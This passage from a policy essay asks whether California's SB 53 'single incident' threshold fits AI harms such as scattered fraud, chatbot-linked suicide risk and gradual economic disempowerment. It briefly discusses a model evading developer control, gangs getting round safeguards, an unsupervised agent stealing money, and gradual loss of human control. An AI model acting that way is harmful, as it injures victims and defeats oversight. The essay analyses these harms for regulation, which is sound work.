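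The nuclear model does not solve the problem of cumulative harm. The 2004 changes to the Paris Convention give victims 30 years to claim for injury, which allows for cancers that develop slowly, but the longer period helps only if there is a release to count from.

### Many unconnected misuses

The people who made sexualised images with Grok did not work together, and each chose their own victims, but they all used a tool that produced the images they asked for. A single user with a photo editor could always do this to one person. When millions of people can use the same model, they can all exploit a weakness in it at once.

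That worries insurers. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an AI agent that went wrong at one company, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which adds that existing methods have difficulty modelling losses that spread across many industries and countries.

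Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario is not a forecast, and it comes from AIUC, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if customers worry about large losses.

The insurance argument for event-based law applies unchanged to AI harms that have no discrete accident. A reactor accident produces linked claims because the victims live near the same plant, and a flaw in an AI model does so because the victims or their attackers use the same software. An insurer would want to count all the losses from such a flaw together, although they have no common place, date or culprit.

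Whether misuse overloads responders depends on its timing. If someone posts instructions for exploiting a flaw and thousands of people try them in the same week, banks' fraud departments and the police could be overwhelmed. The same misuses spread over three years would burden them but would not be an emergency.

#### Four hundred gangs and one flaw

Suppose 400 unrelated gangs discover that a widely used model will impersonate a victim's relatives convincingly if they word the request in a certain way. Each gang steals $5 million, by taking $5,000 from each of 1,000 people. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold. The number of incidents depends on how a court counts them:

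| What counts as an incident | Number of incidents | Loss in each | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw in the model | 1 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Each gang's campaign | 400 | $5 million | No |
| Each victim's loss | 400,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Each week of thefts, spread evenly over 20 weeks | 20 | $100 million | No |

Counting by the flaw has some merit. In the New York case of the two walls, the court traced the cause back only as far as the walls because the policy covered the contractors' liability, and the contractors were responsible for the walls but not the rain. SB 53 similarly regulates developers, who are responsible for their models' flaws but not for the gangs' motives.

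A court would probably still count at least 400 incidents. The statute refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so the incident seems to be the model's conduct in each fraud, not the defect that made all the frauds possible. Legislators also deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill. Even with those words, 400 gangs that didn't know of one another would be unlikely to form one scheme.

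If the court does count the thefts as one incident, the $2 billion would meet the test for property loss, but theft by false pretence counts only if no human is meaningfully supervising the model. A gang whose members read the replies and choose the next victim is supervising the model, so its thefts would not qualify. If a gang sets an agent running and only collects the money, its thefts might qualify.

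The state could argue instead that the model had evaded its developer's control, which is also on the list. But the model did what its users asked, so it is more natural to say that the gangs got round the developer's safeguards. The law also excludes risks from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, and the developer could argue that this covers the model's scripts.

So the fraud would probably fall outside the law even without the single-incident clause. But if one gang left a single agent to steal the whole $2 billion unsupervised, the state would have a good case on every point. The requirement that no human be supervising the model may therefore exclude more AI-assisted fraud than the single-incident clause does. Making sexualised images falls outside the law for a simpler reason, because it is not one of the listed crimes.

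### Continuing exposure of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this rate to roughly 800 million weekly users and arrived at about 1.2 million people a week.

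That is a count of people who show signs of distress, and most of them would probably be in distress even without a chatbot. The count is also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its software would miss some real cases, and if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who showed no signs of distress, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, two-thirds of the total.

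The figure still shows how easily a small effect could pass a threshold of 50 deaths. If the chatbot's replies caused a death that would not otherwise have happened in one in a million of those weekly cases, about 62 people a year would die. Nobody knows the true rate. ChatGPT also directs people to crisis helplines, so it could prevent more deaths than it causes.

CSIS notes that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven more families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

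#### Better records than most slow harms, but no better proof of cause

Lawyers in these cases have much better evidence of exposure than Hanford's neighbours had, because a chatbot company may hold a complete, timestamped record of a conversation. But that record cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

Even deciding whether a reply was harmful can be hard. Clinicians who rated OpenAI's models' replies in sensitive conversations, at the company's request, agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

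Some AI harms can be dated even without a discrete accident, because developers change their models on known days. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and an improved model cut inadequate replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. If a developer instead released a version that gave far worse replies and withdrew it after nine days, an investigator could reasonably treat those nine days as one event, much as they might treat a contaminated batch of medicine. If a model gives slightly bad advice for two years, the harm has no comparable beginning or end.

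The overload argument hardly applies, because the victims live in different places and reach crisis services at different times. The insurance argument applies in part, since one model's behaviour could lead to many claims, as coal dust did. The single-incident test therefore fits a bad release reasonably well but fits a model's ordinary behaviour badly. SB 53 would cover neither, because its list of conduct does not include conversations that encourage suicide.

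### Slow social change

Economists disagree about how much of the employment gap for young workers is due to AI. Even if AI caused the whole gap, nobody could name the company responsible or the day the gap began. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds the same difficulty in what it calls gradual loss of control. Many systems contribute to this loss, and society weakens as it comes to depend on them, without a single initiating agent or defining event.

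Two works in particular have argued that harm of this kind could become a catastrophe.

#### Small disruptions that add up

Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, have usually pictured one sudden disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are bad in total, the same choice that the drafters of disaster law made.

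Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "decisive" picture with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it might once have survived causes a collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, propaganda tailored to each reader has destroyed trust in the news, criminals control millions of insecure household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots break out among people who believe no official source, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

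The collapse does include an event, the cyberattack, and California's definition might cover it if no human was supervising the model that carried it out. But a developer who assessed only that attack would miss most of the danger, because the same blackout in a stable society might mean a miserable week and a large repair bill. An event's severity depends on the state of the society it happens in, which AI has been changing for fifteen years in this scenario.

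Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the accumulative account of AI risk. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. Critics might also say the account is too complicated to predict or monitor. She replies that the complexity makes it more realistic, and that researchers can use it to decide what to watch.

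The second reply is incomplete because a realistic theory can still be useless to an official who needs a number, and Kasirzadeh leaves how to set critical thresholds to other work. Her proposal suits the uncertainty about where to set them better than a threshold would. She wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

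#### Harm without any final event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that need not end in a discrete event such as a blackout. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers have money because employers need their work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century.

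If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. Companies that insist on human staff lose to those that don't. Governments that collect taxes mainly from AI companies have less reason to listen to citizens. When citizens seek political protection for their jobs, companies that have grown rich enough to influence politics oppose them. Eventually people may have little say over their own future.

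A measure of financial damage could miss a large fall in wages. Suppose an economy doubles from $30 trillion to $60 trillion while the share paid in wages falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. Wages drop from $18 trillion to $6 trillion, yet nobody has stolen or destroyed anything, and the usual statistics show a boom. The lost wages would not count toward a severity threshold based on deaths or lost property, even if officials added up the harm over 30 years.

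#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out people's ability to fight back by organising at work, voting out governments and refusing new products. In Jedlička's view, both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition.

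The objection seems right about what the papers emphasize, but it overstates what they leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate against it. The objection makes their scenarios less likely but doesn't show that they are impossible.

Jedlička expects the worst disruption may come from people's reaction to AI, before the most advanced systems arrive. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing all paid work could likewise cause strikes, panics or political upheaval. These events would have dates and places, but no developer would have done anything on California's list. The incident an investigator found would be a reaction to the harm, and the slow change behind it would still have no date.

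### Which of the six reasons hold

The table applies the six reasons behind event-based law to each kind of AI harm. The ratings are judgements, firmest in the last column.

| Reason | One operation | Unconnected misuses | Continuing exposure | Slow social change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Holds | Holds if they come close together | Mostly fails | Applies to state budgets, but not by event |
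| Insurance | Holds | Holds for losses that share a flaw | Holds in part | Fails, since there is rarely a claim to insure |
| Proof | Mostly holds | Holds in part | Good records, but cause is hard to show | Fails |
| Speed and certainty | Holds | Needs a fixed counting period | Holds for a bad release | Fails |
| Rationing | Holds | Supports a limit on the total | Supports a limit on the total | Hardly applies |
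| History | The harm legislators had in mind | Partly in mind, since theft is listed | Not in mind | Not in mind |

Overload and insurance are the two reasons that hold best for unconnected misuses. Both concern losses that arrive together, whether or not one person planned them. The need to ration investigations also supports some minimum for misuses and continuing exposure, because officials cannot investigate every bad AI reply, but they could set that minimum for a year's total as easily as for one incident.

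### The case for keeping the test

A defender of the single-incident test can argue that the threshold would be too easy to pass without it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. If legislators dropped the words "single incident" and counted every serious injury in a year, a harm that struck about one user in 16 million would pass the threshold of 50. Almost any product on that scale would qualify as "catastrophic", including search engines and video sites, so the label would not help regulators decide which ones to worry about.

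The single-event test also gives engineers questions they can investigate, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or breaks into a computer network when left alone. They have no comparable way to find out whether a model will make a country's politics worse over ten years.

The single-event test also makes it easier to assign blame. After a single attack, investigators can ask which safeguard failed and who was responsible for it. A developer whose model is one of many influences on wages or elections may have done nothing wrong, and holding the developer responsible for the whole change seems unfair.

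Narrow duties may also have been necessary to get any law passed. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. A definition that covered every slow harm might have kept the bill from becoming law.

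Other laws deal with everyday harm. Police can pursue the 400 gangs, families can sue over a death, and a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI in June 2026.

### The case against it

Those other laws mostly apply to harms one at a time. A detective in one city sees a family that has lost $5,000, and a judge in a suicide case hears about one person. Neither has any reason to know about the other 399 gangs or the other deaths, and harms that look like bad luck individually may form an obvious pattern when counted together.

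The developer may be the only party able to see that total. Only OpenAI could have estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of planning suicide, and the public knows the estimate because OpenAI chose to publish it. A developer that discovered hundreds of unrelated frauds made possible by the same flaw would probably not violate SB 53 if it fixed the flaw and told nobody.

Individual lawsuits also depend on the defendant's ability to pay, and a victim may have a valid claim against a small company that cannot pay it. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that OpenAI's coverage is reportedly limited to about $300 million. Developers also limit their liability in contracts, which leaves more of the loss with their customers and eventually with consumers.

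SB 53's duties are already light, which weakens the case for using a single-event test to keep them narrow. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Europe sets a low threshold for its light duty to report chemical accidents, while California gave SB 53 a threshold high enough for a much harsher law. A duty to report large totals of similar harms would not make developers liable for those harms.

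The argument about 800 million users is harder to answer, because the same threshold of 50 would be meaningless for a yearly total. But harms could still be added together under a different threshold. Regulators could compare deaths or losses with the number of users, or look for a sudden rise, as they do with side effects of medicines.

Developers do not always see the total harm either. A company that lets people download its model cannot watch what they do with it. Even a company that keeps its model on its own computers sees users' conversations but not the harm that follows, which others record, such as banks for thefts and coroners for deaths. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's safety reporting system, where analysts could combine such reports without first deciding whether any one was severe.

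The objection from hidden totals is therefore strongest for unconnected misuses and continuing exposure, where records exist and somebody could add them up. It adds little for a single large attack, which the test already suits. It doesn't help with slow social change, because no developer has records showing its share of a fall in wages, and a better definition of "incident" would not produce them.
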